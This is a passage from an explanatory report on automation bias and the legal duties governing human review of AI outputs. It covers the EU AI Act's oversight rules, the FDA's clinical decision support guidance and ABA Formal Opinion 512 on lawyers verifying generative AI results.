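Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the duty concerning awareness falls on the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions, but only the deployer controls workload and working conditions, which also affect automation bias. They argue that deployers should share the duty as far as they control these factors, although Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

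Providers may also treat a printed notice as enough to meet the duty. Skitka's experiment suggests that a notice alone would be weak protection.

Enforcement will be difficult because one bad decision rarely proves automation bias. The reviewer might have made the same mistake alone, and a court may not know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, including how quickly people made decisions. An organisation that keeps audit results and records of reviewers' first opinions would have far better evidence.

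The Act has stricter rules for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police, border and asylum work if they consider the requirement disproportionate. For searches of stored footage, Article 26(10) also bars police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. A second reviewer who only compares the same photographs would satisfy Article 14(5) but add no new evidence.

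These duties don't apply yet because an amending law postponed them (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include many in policing and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as many medical devices.

### American rules for clinicians and lawyers

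The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device. Federal law exempts decision-support software that meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, which excludes most of the radiology tools described earlier.

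The FDA explains the exemption in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. In the 2022 version, the FDA warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, or when a clinician has little time. In a January 2026 revision, it relaxed its approach to single recommendations where only one option is clinically appropriate.

Clinicians can check a recommendation shown beside the relevant passage of the patient's record and the guideline, but a risk score alone gives them almost nothing to review. The guidance covers which software the FDA will regulate. It doesn't specify how many outputs a hospital should check or what a doctor must do with a particular one, so hospitals and doctors can still use an exempt product badly.

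The main national guidance for lawyers is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. ABA opinions are advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules. According to the opinion, a lawyer who relies on generative AI without appropriate independent verification may breach the duty of competence. How much verification is appropriate depends on the tool and the task.

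Lawyers may need to check less when they use a tool designed for legal work, particularly if past experience gives them good reason to rely on it. The opinion gives the example of a tool that summarises a large set of contracts. A lawyer who has compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate doesn't necessarily have to read every contract in the full set.

Relying on experience with a tool is sensible as long as that experience includes a proper test. A lawyer who has used a tool for a year without checking its answers knows only that nobody has complained. The size of the test also matters. If 20 summaries contain no errors, up to about 14% of the remaining summaries could still be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for a first look through old leases, but probably not for finding the one clause that could stop a merger.

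Court filings leave much less room for sampling. Under the opinion, lawyers should review AI output for accuracy before filing it, including its citations and legal analysis, because they must not make false statements to a court. Managers also have to set clear policies on AI and make sure the people they supervise have suitable training. A "verified" mark doesn't fulfil any of these duties, and a partner who signs a brief is still responsible for a citation that a junior colleague accepted because the software marked it as verified.
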